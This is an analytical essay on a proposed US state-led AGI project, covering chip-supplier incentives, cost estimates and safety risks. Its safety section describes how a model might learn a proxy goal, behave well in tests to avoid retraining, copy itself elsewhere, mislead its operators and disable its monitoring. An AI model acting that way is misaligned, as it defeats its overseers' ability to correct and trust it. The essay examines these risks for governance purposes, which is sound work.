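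Huang has opposed keeping chips from China, a policy that a supplier would support if it simply wanted to frighten Congress about the country. In May 2025 he called American export controls a failure, after they left Nvidia with billions of dollars of chips it couldn't sell. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, he said America must win the global AI race (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). He also defended selling older chips abroad, including to China, if the government allowed it, which Senator Katie Britt called "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang's position is coherent if America wins by having the world depend on its technology, but it is also the position that would sell the most chips.

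The hearing was mainly about smuggling. Huang said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

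Smuggling matters to the case for an AGI project because an American lead depends partly on China not having the same chips. Nvidia gets paid when it sells to a computer maker, wherever the computer ends up, so it has little financial reason to look hard for diverted chips unless the government requires it to. Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them, which could be true whether or not Nvidia checked carefully.

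Huang did offer some remedies, including a tool called Fleet Intelligence that helps verify where chips are, though he conceded that not every customer or country would accept it. He was less forthcoming in a private interview with congressional investigators. The committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", together roughly one for every page of the transcript, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Lawyers advise witnesses not to guess, and a chief executive can't know every customer, so the count is poor evidence of concealment. But Congress might not learn much more if it asked him how many chips an AGI project would need in its fifth year.

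Safety rules for frontier models would cost Nvidia less than they cost the labs, which will do most of the testing. Nvidia will also sell chips to the data centres that Trump wants built. He renewed his support for building them when he announced the voluntary safety accord, which came out of a September 2026 White House meeting that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

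### Whether falling chip shares change the incentive

The main American index of chip shares fell by more than 10% in both October and November 2026, the first time since 2008 that it had fallen that much two months in a row (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). It recovered to 10,000 in early December, then lost 6.4% in a day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). If investors are right to worry about private demand, government orders should be worth more to suppliers.

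Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. A government order at that price adds $30,000 of profit if the chip would otherwise go unsold, but nothing if the order only replaces another sale. The order is therefore worth $3,000 on average if the chip has a 10% chance of otherwise going unsold, and $12,000 if that chance is 40%. In the shading model described earlier, approval would be worth four times as much to the chip maker in the second case, so it would have reason to shade its estimates four times as far.

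The autumn's figures don't establish that demand has weakened that much. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn over many years, so they can fall while factories are fully booked. The index was also 35.9% higher on 2 December than at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). But a supplier with a full order book can still worry about demand in 2030, so a multiyear government contract is valuable as insurance.

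### Why a supplier might prefer to stay out

Suppliers that can already sell everything they make have less need for a state project. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold all its memory production for 2026, and Nvidia said a month later that its cloud processors were sold out. Such companies mostly have to choose between customers, and the government can be a demanding customer.

The DX rating that the US-China commission proposed would limit that choice. A supplier generally has to accept a rated order and can't charge more for it than for a comparable ordinary one. If a cloud company offered Nvidia a premium for early delivery, Nvidia might have to turn it down and fill the project's order first. The cloud company might then design more of its own chips, as Google and Amazon already do.

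Congress could go further and limit profits, as it did during the Second World War, when officials could reclaim profits they judged excessive. DuPont took only its costs plus a fee of one dollar for its work on the Manhattan Project's plutonium plants, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. Similar terms would leave Nvidia's shareholders with almost no profit from the work. The government has also begun to ask for ownership stakes. In August 2025 it took about 10% of Intel, paid for largely with grants it had already promised the company.

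A crash programme would probably mean tighter export limits too. The White House already says that America's most advanced chips must go to American companies, and it would make little sense to spend hundreds of billions of dollars racing China while selling it the chips it needs to catch up. Nvidia could lose more in foreign sales than it gained from the project.

But the government's dependence on Nvidia limits how hard it can bargain. When Huang briefly left the company in November 2026, Trump called him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about bringing him back, according to Mollman and Feldman. An administration so anxious to keep Nvidia's chief executive in place may not push hard for lower prices.

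### Whether any supplier has asked for the project

No chip maker, memory maker, cloud firm or power company appears to have publicly called for a state-led AGI project. But they have asked for, or gladly accepted, benefits that such a project would bring, such as federal computing contracts and faster approval for power plants. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's "sovereign AI" is closer to a sales pitch for many national projects than an argument for a single American project.

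Palantir has come closest to calling for a state-led AGI project. In a June 2024 essay in the *Washington Post*, its chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska called for a new Manhattan Project to keep control of the most advanced AI for the battlefield. This weapons programme could succeed without anyone building AGI, but it would buy a lot of what Palantir sells. The essay appeared five months before the US-China commission, whose members included Helberg, made its own proposal. The timing may be a coincidence, since the commission's idea seems to have come from Kuiken.

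## What the project would cost, and what the figures leave out

No advocate of a state-led AGI project appears to have published a budget for one. The US-China commission gave no figure, and the figure from Eric Schmidt's earlier AI commission was for ordinary research.

The largest figure comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that Congress would "appropriate trillions for chips and power" and that a government AGI project would be under way by about 2028, with a "trillion-dollar cluster" of chips. He called this mainly a prediction, but he also argued that a government project was the only sane option, so it's fair to count him as an advocate.

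| Who | When | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt's commission | March 2021 | $32 billion a year by 2026 | Basic AI research and development, with no AGI project |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | "Trillions" | Chips and power for a government AGI project, over no stated period |
| US-China commission | November 2024 | None | An AGI project run through contracts with companies |
| Lehane, for OpenAI | October 2025 | None for the cost to taxpayers | Tax credits, grants and loans for AI infrastructure, with no AGI project |

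Aschenbrenner's figure of "trillions" is evidence that advocates don't always give low estimates. But he wasn't asking anyone to vote for the money, and someone drafting a bill would have more reason to name a smaller sum. Nobody can test his figure as a budget either, because he didn't say how many years it would cover.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Berg and Ho (2025) made the most careful public estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, and they weren't recommending a project. They started from two earlier projects. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American economic output in a year, and NASA took about 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo moon programme. In the economy of 2025, those shares came to $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

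They then worked out how much compute the larger sum would buy over three years. They assumed that 80% of the money would go on hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip could do about 22 billion operations a second for each dollar it cost, and they expected that to improve by 30% a year. They imagined all the chips working on one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of full speed, with a less precise number format that doubles the speed:

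0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

That is nearly 6,000 times their figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

As a cross-check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales forward and assumed that the project got most of the chips in the country. They arrived at about $230 billion of hardware a year and the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought power plants of that size might cost only about $8 billion, so even at three times that price, they would add little to the cost of the chips.

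Both calculations estimate how much compute a given amount of money, or a given share of the country's chips, would provide, but not what AGI would cost, because nobody knows how much compute it takes. Berg and Ho also assumed plenty of political support, and they acknowledged leaving out how much a national project would raise chip prices.

If American output in 2026 is about $32 trillion, Berg and Ho's Manhattan share becomes $128 billion a year and their Apollo share $256 billion. If chips improved by the 30% that Berg and Ho expected, the Apollo share would buy about 36% more compute than it did in 2025. A shortage of chips could easily cancel that gain.

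### Private spending has overtaken the comparison

Even a government programme with Apollo's share of output would now spend much less than private companies do, and one with the Manhattan Project's share would spend less than Microsoft alone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the planned capital spending of five companies at up to $828 billion for 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, up to $88 billion.

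The comparison is a bit unfair, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX also builds rockets. The companies also use much of their compute to serve customers and split the rest among rival models. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the country's AI compute would give the largest project four to five times as much as before, without buying more chips. A government could therefore run the world's biggest AGI effort without outspending the industry, but only by taking over compute that the companies are using, and they would want payment. If the government instead had to outspend the private labs to get well ahead of them, the project would cost far more than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests.

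Companies find their own spending hard to predict. Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked the forecasts of the four largest spenders. In January 2026 they expected to spend a little over $640 billion combined that year, and by October their forecast had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Companies can choose to build more, so this wasn't an overrun in the usual sense. But an official who had budgeted the January total would have been about $80 billion short by October.

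The government spends far less on AI than the five companies do. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers commitments from more than 15 agencies to use AI in science. At $828 billion a year, the companies spend $5 billion in a little over two days.

The $5 billion also covers more than one year. The Pentagon's part includes over $200 million for fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion for 2027, according to GovCon Wire. Not all of the mission's money is new, either. The think tank IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* traced most of the Energy Department's early funding to its regular annual budget. Officials who want a programme to look big can add up several years of spending and include money that agencies already had. They could also make an AGI project look cheaper by leaving out the staff and laboratories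 that agencies already pay for.

### A worked budget

The Epoch AI shares cover chips and the buildings and power to run them. A real project would need much more. The table below is in billions of dollars a year. Its first three lines divide up the Manhattan share (low) and the Apollo share (high) of 2026 output. The other lines are assumptions, meant to show which of them matter.

| Item | Low | High | Assumption |
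|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and their replacement | 102 | 205 | 80% of the Manhattan or Apollo share |
| Buildings | 23 | 46 | What remains of the share after chips and electricity |
| Electricity | 3 | 5 | 3.7 or 7.4 gigawatts all year, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour |
| **Subtotal** | **128** | **256** | |
| Staff | 2 | 10 | 5,000 people at $400,000 each, or 10,000 at $1 million |
| Security against state spies | 3 | 26 | 2% or 10% of the subtotal |
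| Safety research | 1 | 51 | A small programme, or a fifth of the subtotal |
| Outside testing | 0.1 | 2 | A few small teams, or a large permanent body |
| Buying a private lab | 0 | 85 | Contracts only, or OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation, paid over ten years without interest |
| **Total** | **134** | **430** | |

The lines below the subtotal add about 5% in the low case and 68% in the high case. Buying OpenAI accounts for nearly half of the high-case addition. Buying Anthropic as well, at the $2 trillion valuation it has been aiming for, would add another $200 billion a year, almost as much as the chips. The government could avoid these purchase costs by contracting with the labs, but not by seizing them, because the Constitution requires it to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. An advocate who hasn't chosen between contracts and ownership has therefore left open the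 decision that affects the total most.

Safety research makes the next largest difference to the cost. It needs a lot of compute because researchers have to run large models to find out how they behave. A project could set aside a fifth of its existing chips for this, which would add nothing to the budget but would slow down training. Or it could buy more chips for an extra $51 billion. An advocate who promises both serious safety work and the fastest possible training has to include that $51 billion in the estimate.

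Security could cost anything from a negligible amount to tens of billions of dollars. Advocates can hardly call it optional, because the threat of spying is one of their main arguments for a state project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Aschenbrenner wants extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection for the data centres. Some of the cost would fall outside the security budget. If good researchers refuse to work under those conditions, the project will have to pay the others more or accept slower progress.

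Outside testing is by far the cheapest item. Even at $2 billion a year, it comes to less than half a percent of the high total, so its price is a poor reason for leaving it out. Waiting for the results could cost much more. The high version of the project spends about $700 million a day on chips, buildings and electricity. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a 60-day wait between models for private labs. If the project had to observe the same wait and its chips sat idle, it would waste about $42 billion. The chips could do other useful work during the wait, including safety tests, but a project manager with a fixed budget would still have a financial reason to want it short.

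Chips also wear out or become obsolete. Berg and Ho spread the cost of a chip over four years. At that rate, a project that owns $400 billion of chips has to spend $100 billion a year to replace them. If chips make up 80% of the cost of Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster, replacing them would cost $200 billion a year. An advocate who gives only the construction price leaves this out, and Congress would discover this expense about four years later, when cancelling the project would mean writing off everything it had already paid for.

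Over five years, the table's low and high totals come to $670 billion and about $2.2 trillion, so Aschenbrenner's "trillions" is high but not absurd. Neither total includes overruns. An overrun of 28%, the average for the transport projects Flyvbjerg studied, would add $38 billion a year to the low total.

### Could falling prices make these figures too high?

Compute keeps getting cheaper, so an early estimate of what a fixed amount will cost may well prove too high. If prices fall by about 23% a year, as Berg and Ho assumed, the equivalent of $100 billion of chips in 2026 would cost about $46 billion in 2029. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If private labs reach AGI with their own money before a state project has finished its data centres, taxpayers will have paid for many unneeded chips.

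This is a good argument if the project has a fixed target, such as one model that matches people at nearly all mental work. It is weaker if the aim is to win a race, because cheaper compute also helps the other side. The large companies have responded to better chips by buying more of them. The four that Fitzgerald tracks will spend roughly twice as much in 2026 as the $350 billion or more that Luong cited for 2025. The US-China commission wants to race, so its project would probably buy more chips too. Faster progress in chips also makes the old ones obsolete sooner. If they last three years instead of four, maintaining a $400 billion stock of chips costs $133 billion a year.

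### Golden Dome

The missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, now called Golden Dome, shows how widely official and outside cost estimates for a security programme can differ. Trump first put its cost at $175 billion. In April 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, raised that to $185 billion over the next decade, saying the extra money would speed up some space systems. A month later the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

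The two figures measure different things. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates the cost of a system that CBO's analysts designed from the wording of the order, because the Pentagon hadn't released its plans. They included 20 years of operating costs, which Guetlein's figure may leave out. But just over $1 trillion of CBO's total is for developing and buying the system. Even if half of that fell outside Guetlein's decade, the rest would be nearly three times his figure.

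Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in what each side expects to build. Orbital weapons that would shoot down missiles soon after launch make up about 70% of CBO's acquisition costs. According to Defense One (2026), they would cost about $730 billion and stop only about ten missiles, and Guetlein has conceded that such weapons may be too expensive to build. Without them, CBO's acquisition estimate would drop to a little over $300 billion. That is still well above $185 billion, but ordinary disagreements about scope could explain much of the difference.

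Golden Dome is therefore not a proven case of understatement, because $185 billion may be about right for a much smaller shield than the one in Trump's order. If so, the public has been promised the larger shield but told the price of the smaller one. An advocate of an AGI project could easily do the same by promising the more ambitious of the US-China commission's two targets and giving Congress the price of the other.

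Congress had already approved $24.4 billion for Golden Dome in 2025, before CBO published its estimate. In August 2026 David Mosher, who heads CBO's national security analysis, said that the Golden Dome office had repeatedly refused to brief CBO's analysts (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief*, 2026). "I know nothing about what they're actually building," he said. The office finally briefed CBO five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September, according to Novelly (*Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*, 2026). Guetlein has correctly criticised the $1.2 trillion figure for not estimating what his office is building, but his office had withheld the details CBO needed to estimate that.

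Defense One (2026) quotes Guetlein as saying that his office has released little because "the intelligence threat is so high". Even if he is right about the threat, it doesn't explain why his office refused for months to brief CBO, a congressional agency that regularly works on defence programmes. Mosher said that a briefing probably wouldn't have changed the estimate, because CBO's task was to price the order.

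### Who would check the bill

CBO estimated the cost of Golden Dome without waiting for a bill, after Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, requested it in a letter. He also asked how adversaries might respond, how likely an arms race was and what it would cost to keep up with one. A senator could send a similar letter about an AGI project now.

Auditors are another check once spending begins, and annual budgets are a third. In November 2026 the Republican-led Senate appropriations committee proposed cutting Trump's Golden Dome request. The committee also thought the programme's reliance on reconciliation "threatens" its success, Lawrence (2026) reports in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. Reconciliation lets a Senate majority pass certain spending without the 60 votes that most bills need. Only about $400 million of the $17.5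 billion request was in the Pentagon's ordinary budget. An AGI project funded mainly through reconciliation would face the annual check less often.

Secrecy would weaken all of these checks. American intelligence agencies publish their total spending but not what each programme costs. The few people cleared to see a classified AGI project's accounts couldn't publish them, so nobody outside could point out a missing cost. In the shading model described earlier, a low cost estimate had a 90% chance of being exposed. If secrecy cut that to 45%, the best amount of shading would double from 1.1 to 2.2, which is still only a third of the figure for risk.

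Even if the project were secret, outsiders could make a reasonable guess at its spending on chips and, from that, on electricity. Berg and Ho worked out how much AI hardware the country had largely from Nvidia's published revenue, and an unnamed customer buying $100 billion of chips a year would stand out in those accounts. Outsiders would have far more trouble finding out how much the project spent on safety research or on keeping spies out, and officials could cut either without anyone outside noticing.

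## Which safety risks the case for a state project leaves out

Even if an AGI project cost what its advocates promised, the developers could lose control of the model, a rival could steal it or attack the project, secrecy could hide accidents, or a few officials could end up with too much power. The US-China commission's recommendation covers none of these risks. Other advocates discuss most of them at length, which makes it harder to accuse those advocates of hiding them, but they rarely give a figure for how likely a disaster is.

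### How each risk would come about

Loss of control would probably begin in training. Developers reward a model for results they can measure, so it may learn a goal that earns the reward but isn't quite what they wanted. It could then behave well in tests, because failing them would lead to retraining, and the project would use it to build the next model. More computing power and avoiding shutdown both help with almost any goal, so a capable system might copy itself elsewhere or mislead its operators. If it is better than its engineers at hacking and persuasion, they may not get the chance to correct it as they would an ordinary software fault. A crash programme would leave them less time to test for these problems.

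A model's weights are files, so a spy could steal them through an employee, a hacked network or a compromised part in the data centre. A rival could then run the model without paying to train it, and the American lead would be gone. Losing the lead would also hurt safety, because a project that is a year ahead can spend months on testing without being overtaken. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at the labs assume China has probably penetrated the labs already. Security measures that might keep spies out would slow the labs down relative to their competitors.

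A rival that can't steal the model may try to stop the project. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. Everyone they asked about secrecy agreed that the project would use too much energy to hide. If China's leaders believed that an American AGI could disable their nuclear weapons, they would have reason to act before it was finished. They could hack the data centre, withhold parts that only Chinese factories make or, in the worst case, bomb the site. The Harrises mention attacks costing about $20,000 that could shut down multibillion-dollar infrastructure for six months. They also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI programmes from its first day, so some of the danger of escalation would come from the American plan itself.

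The secrecy that protects a state project from spies also hides its accidents. Suppose a model in a classified data centre disables part of its monitoring during a test. Few people have clearance to know, and a manager with a deadline calls it a software fault and orders a patch. Congress never hears about it, and neither does another team that is about to run the same test on a larger model. Private labs hide problems too, but a reporter who obtains a lab's emails can usually publish them, whereas an employee who leaks classified files can go to prison.

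Giving a few people too much power would be dangerous even if everything else went well. A president who wants to break the law today needs thousands of soldiers, officials and analysts to cooperate, and some will refuse. An AGI could do much of their work and might never refuse. Officials with access to it could spy on opponents, spread propaganda or break into computers, and anyone trying to stop them would have weaker tools. The Harrises warn that a political appointee with a four-year term might have more power than any leader in history.

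Reducing one of these risks can increase another. If only twenty people understand the model, spies have fewer people to bribe, but fewer people can report an accident or object to an illegal order.

### The argument that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons to think a race would be disastrous. They write about superintelligence rather than AGI, because it gives the clearest case for a military advantage. They start from two assumptions that they think an advocate of racing needs:

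1. The first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which arrives suddenly and is large enough to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents.
2. Governments act rationally, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that if both assumptions are true, a race becomes dangerous in three ways, though they don't claim that either is true.

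The first danger is war, because China would see an American project as a threat to its survival, just as Americans would see a Chinese one. If Chinese spies can steal the work, China keeps pace and the United States gains little by racing, but if they can't, China may attack. China might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then it would have no programme to race against. The United States could try to hide its progress, but that is hard with enormous data centres. China might also hold off if it thought it could still win, but the race would have to be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

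Losing control also becomes more likely, and the consequences worse. A system that could defeat any army would be a catastrophe if it escaped. AI would have to improve very fast to give one country a decisive advantage, since otherwise rivals would catch up. Methods that controlled one model might fail on a much more capable successor, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

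The third danger is to democracy at home. People with an AGI that could overpower any foreign army could also use it to overpower their own Congress and courts. An American victory in the race might therefore destroy the democracy its advocates wanted to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer that neither race, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did.

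On these numbers, a country doesn't need to trust its rival much to hold back. Suppose the United States puts the probability that China will hold back at p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

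But the result depends a lot on how bad winning the race would be. Suppose officials think they could control the AI and avoid a war, so racing alone is worth 9.5 points to them instead of 2. They should then hold back only if p is above two-thirds. If racing alone is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who already thinks the project is safe will therefore find the argument unconvincing, and advocates have reason to present the project as safe.

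### Whether the two assumptions hold

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe serious disagreement about the first assumption. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other researchers expect spying to wipe out any advantage. If they are right, there is less to gain from racing and less reason to attack a country that races. But China would act on what it believed, and even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

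On the second assumption, Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. That weakens both the American case for a race and Katzke and Futerman's prediction of war, because a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously won't bomb a data centre to prevent it. An American crash programme might well persuade China to take it seriously.

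The argument is stronger against some advocates than others. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the Harrises both expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage, so they have to explain why China would do nothing to stop the United States from getting it first. The commission asks only for American "leadership" in AGI and never says what the United States would gain by being first, so the argument has less force against it. An advocate could also want only a modest lead, but that is a weak reason for a crash programme.

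A more serious limitation is that Katzke and Futerman compare racing with cooperation, not a state project with several private labs. If the labs would build superintelligence anyway, China could sabotage them instead, which the Harrises think is just as likely. Katzke and Futerman's argument counts against a state project in particular only if the project would move faster, look more threatening or concentrate more power than the private work it replaced. A programme that its sponsors named after the Manhattan Project would probably look more threatening.

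The two sides also disagree about whether cooperation is realistic. The Harrises reported in 2025 that no national-security professional they had spoken to took the idea of cooperating with China or Russia seriously. They cited Russia's violations of a missile treaty as one reason. But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and five co-authors, sets out a detailed plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the six don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down. An advocate who presents Congress with a choice between winning the race and losing it leaves out the option of delay.

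### What four advocacy texts cover

The table compares four texts: the commission's recommendation, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* in which Aschenbrenner argues for a government project, the Harrises' book-length proposal, and the home page of the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. The home page is the least direct comparison because it promotes a race for "Super Intelligence" and the Genesis Mission, but not an AGI project.

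| | USCC, 2024 | Situational Awareness, 2024 | *America's Superintelligence Project*, 2025 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of inaction | Implied | Yes | Yes | Implied |
| Loss of control | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Theft of the model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sabotage or attack | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accidents hidden by secrecy | No | No | Yes | No |
| Power in too few hands | No | Mostly in private labs | Yes | No |
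| Probability of a disaster | None | None | 10–80% for loss of control | None |
| Money for safety | None | None | Requested, with no amount | None |

The commission and the White House omitted the project risks rather than understating them. The White House page is publicity, so few people would expect it to discuss catastrophe. The commission has less of an excuse, since it was asking Congress to pay for the project.

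The Harrises come closest to a full account. They name all five risks and report that alignment researchers typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10% to 80%. They also say the project would cost significantly more than the $300 billion a year that they expected the big cloud companies to spend in 2025. But they ask only for a "significant" budget of compute and staff for control research.

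After reporting those estimates, the Harrises write that they are optimistic that the project can solve control "well enough". They may have good reasons to be more hopeful than the researchers they interviewed, but they needed to explain them. They also write that the alternative to their recommendations is a world in which China builds superintelligence first or America can't control its own. This treats loss of control as a risk of doing nothing, even though their project could also cause it. Comparing the options this way makes the project look safer than their own evidence suggests.

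Aschenbrenner (2024) is frank about loss of control but vague about its likelihood. He calls the problem "solvable" but warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic". "Could easily" might mean 5% or 50%, so nobody can show that it understates the risk. In the chapter on the project, he imagines officials having to choose between delaying a training run for three months and keeping ahead of China, and admits he isn't confident that a government would handle such choices well.

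Aschenbrenner has a weaker answer on the risk of a power grab. He worries that the head of a private lab could use superintelligence to seize control of the government, and adds in a footnote that the head wouldn't need employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. As safeguards on the state, he relies on its long-tested institutions, including generals who refuse illegal orders. But if AI can replace a lab's employees, it can replace many of the people who serve under those generals too. He does suggest that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, and that the project shouldn't be hidden from Congress as the Manhattan Project was.

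Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest. In 2024 he founded an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, to bet on AGI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that it managed more than $1.5 billion. If Congress spent trillions on chips and power, many companies in those businesses and their investors would gain. This gave Aschenbrenner a reason to play down anything that might deter Congress, yet he discussed loss of control at length. He was also worried about theft before he founded the firm, having written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security before the company fired him, allegedly for leaking. Someone who sincerely expects AGI soon might well both write about it and invest in it.

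Aschenbrenner and the Harrises had another reason to mention loss of control. Both argue that private labs are too careless to be trusted with superintelligence, and they could hardly make that case without mentioning the danger.

### The case that a state project would be safer

There is a good case that the government would do better than the labs. The best account of it is in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. The paper lists three main benefits of merging the Western labs' work: the labs would stop racing each other, the government could protect the model better, and the project would have more time to pause when it mattered.

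Suppose the leading American lab is three months ahead of its nearest American competitor and twelve months ahead of China. On its own, the lab can pause for only about three months before the competitor overtakes it. A merged project could pause for nearly twelve. If China responded with its own crash programme and halved the gap, the merged project would still have a six-month lead, twice the private lab's, but it would have no lead if China stole the model.

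The benefits therefore depend on security and on China's response, and Forethought's researchers are unsure about both. Merging projects would leave fewer systems to defend, and the combined project could draw on the intelligence agencies for help. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it earlier and harder, or speed up its own work. Even a project with a long lead might not use it to stop, because politicians who had funded a race against China would find stopping hard to justify.

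The government might also get some of the benefits of a state project without running one. It could set security standards for private labs and make all of them pause at once, much as Anthropic's chief executive has proposed. If there were still several labs, they would also keep competing to look responsible. Rival companies have the expertise to find faults in each other's models and a commercial reason to publicise them. A single project would have no such rivals, which could make it easier for an insider to give the model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

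Forethought's researchers think that merging the labs would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are very uncertain. However, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might become a world government, a government-led project is more desirable than a private one, and a project run by several democracies is more desirable than one run by a single country.

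Good design could reduce some of the dangers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features that would make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether to build one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of new models. Both senior managers and ordinary technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the project would have to show that it was safe to continue, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe.

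Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes two safeguards against hidden accidents. Staff could object to a decision anonymously through an official channel, with someone else representing them. Dangerous results would reach the top through an emergency system modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time this took from nine and a half hours to less than one.

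A commission that wanted a safer project could easily have added several of these ideas to its recommendation. They might not work, however, because a project with enormous power could ignore its checks, and Forethought's researchers haven't seen a convincing plan to prevent that. The checks would be most useful early on, before the model was capable enough to help anyone get around them.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared a US national project with lightly regulated private development. They rated the risk of losing control as high in both. The national project came out better on misuse, because fewer people would get hold of dangerous models, but worse on war and lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt. But if the ratings are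 even roughly right, moving the work into government would change which disasters are likely without doing much about loss of control, the one that worries AI researchers most.

### Advocates who distrust the companies

People who want the state to take over AI because they distrust the companies are tempted to dwell on what executives might do and say little about what officials might do. Those who want to win a race face the opposite temptation.

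In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. The essay opens by noting that Anthropic supports a draft bill that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman takes this to mean Anthropic thinks a model "should be permitted" to kill or injure up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for using one legal power doesn't make smaller harms acceptable or legal.

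Ackerman also cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. If he is right, that is an excellent reason to do something drastic, but confiscation by itself would change only who owned the companies. Mostly the same researchers would probably be building similar models in the same data centres, and the officials they worked for might want to beat China.

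Ackerman has spent years reporting critically on the national-security agencies and complains that the AI industry is embedding itself in them. But when Ackerman calls AI a question of sovereignty that "the people must win", it is easy to forget that officials, not the people, would operate the models, and that some of those officials would come from the same agencies.

Opponents of state control have their own bias. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that government ownership would threaten competition, innovation and free speech, and that broad taxes or general rules would address people's concerns better. Those dangers of a state project are real, but a believer in free markets will find them much easier to see than the danger of five companies racing each other to build AGI.

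### Why nobody agrees on the probability

Expert estimates range from less than 1% to 80%, so asking experts doesn't settle how dangerous the project would be. The table gives some of the better-known estimates. The last two rows come from a 2022 tournament in which specialists and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other.

| Who | What they estimated | Answer |
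|---|---|---|
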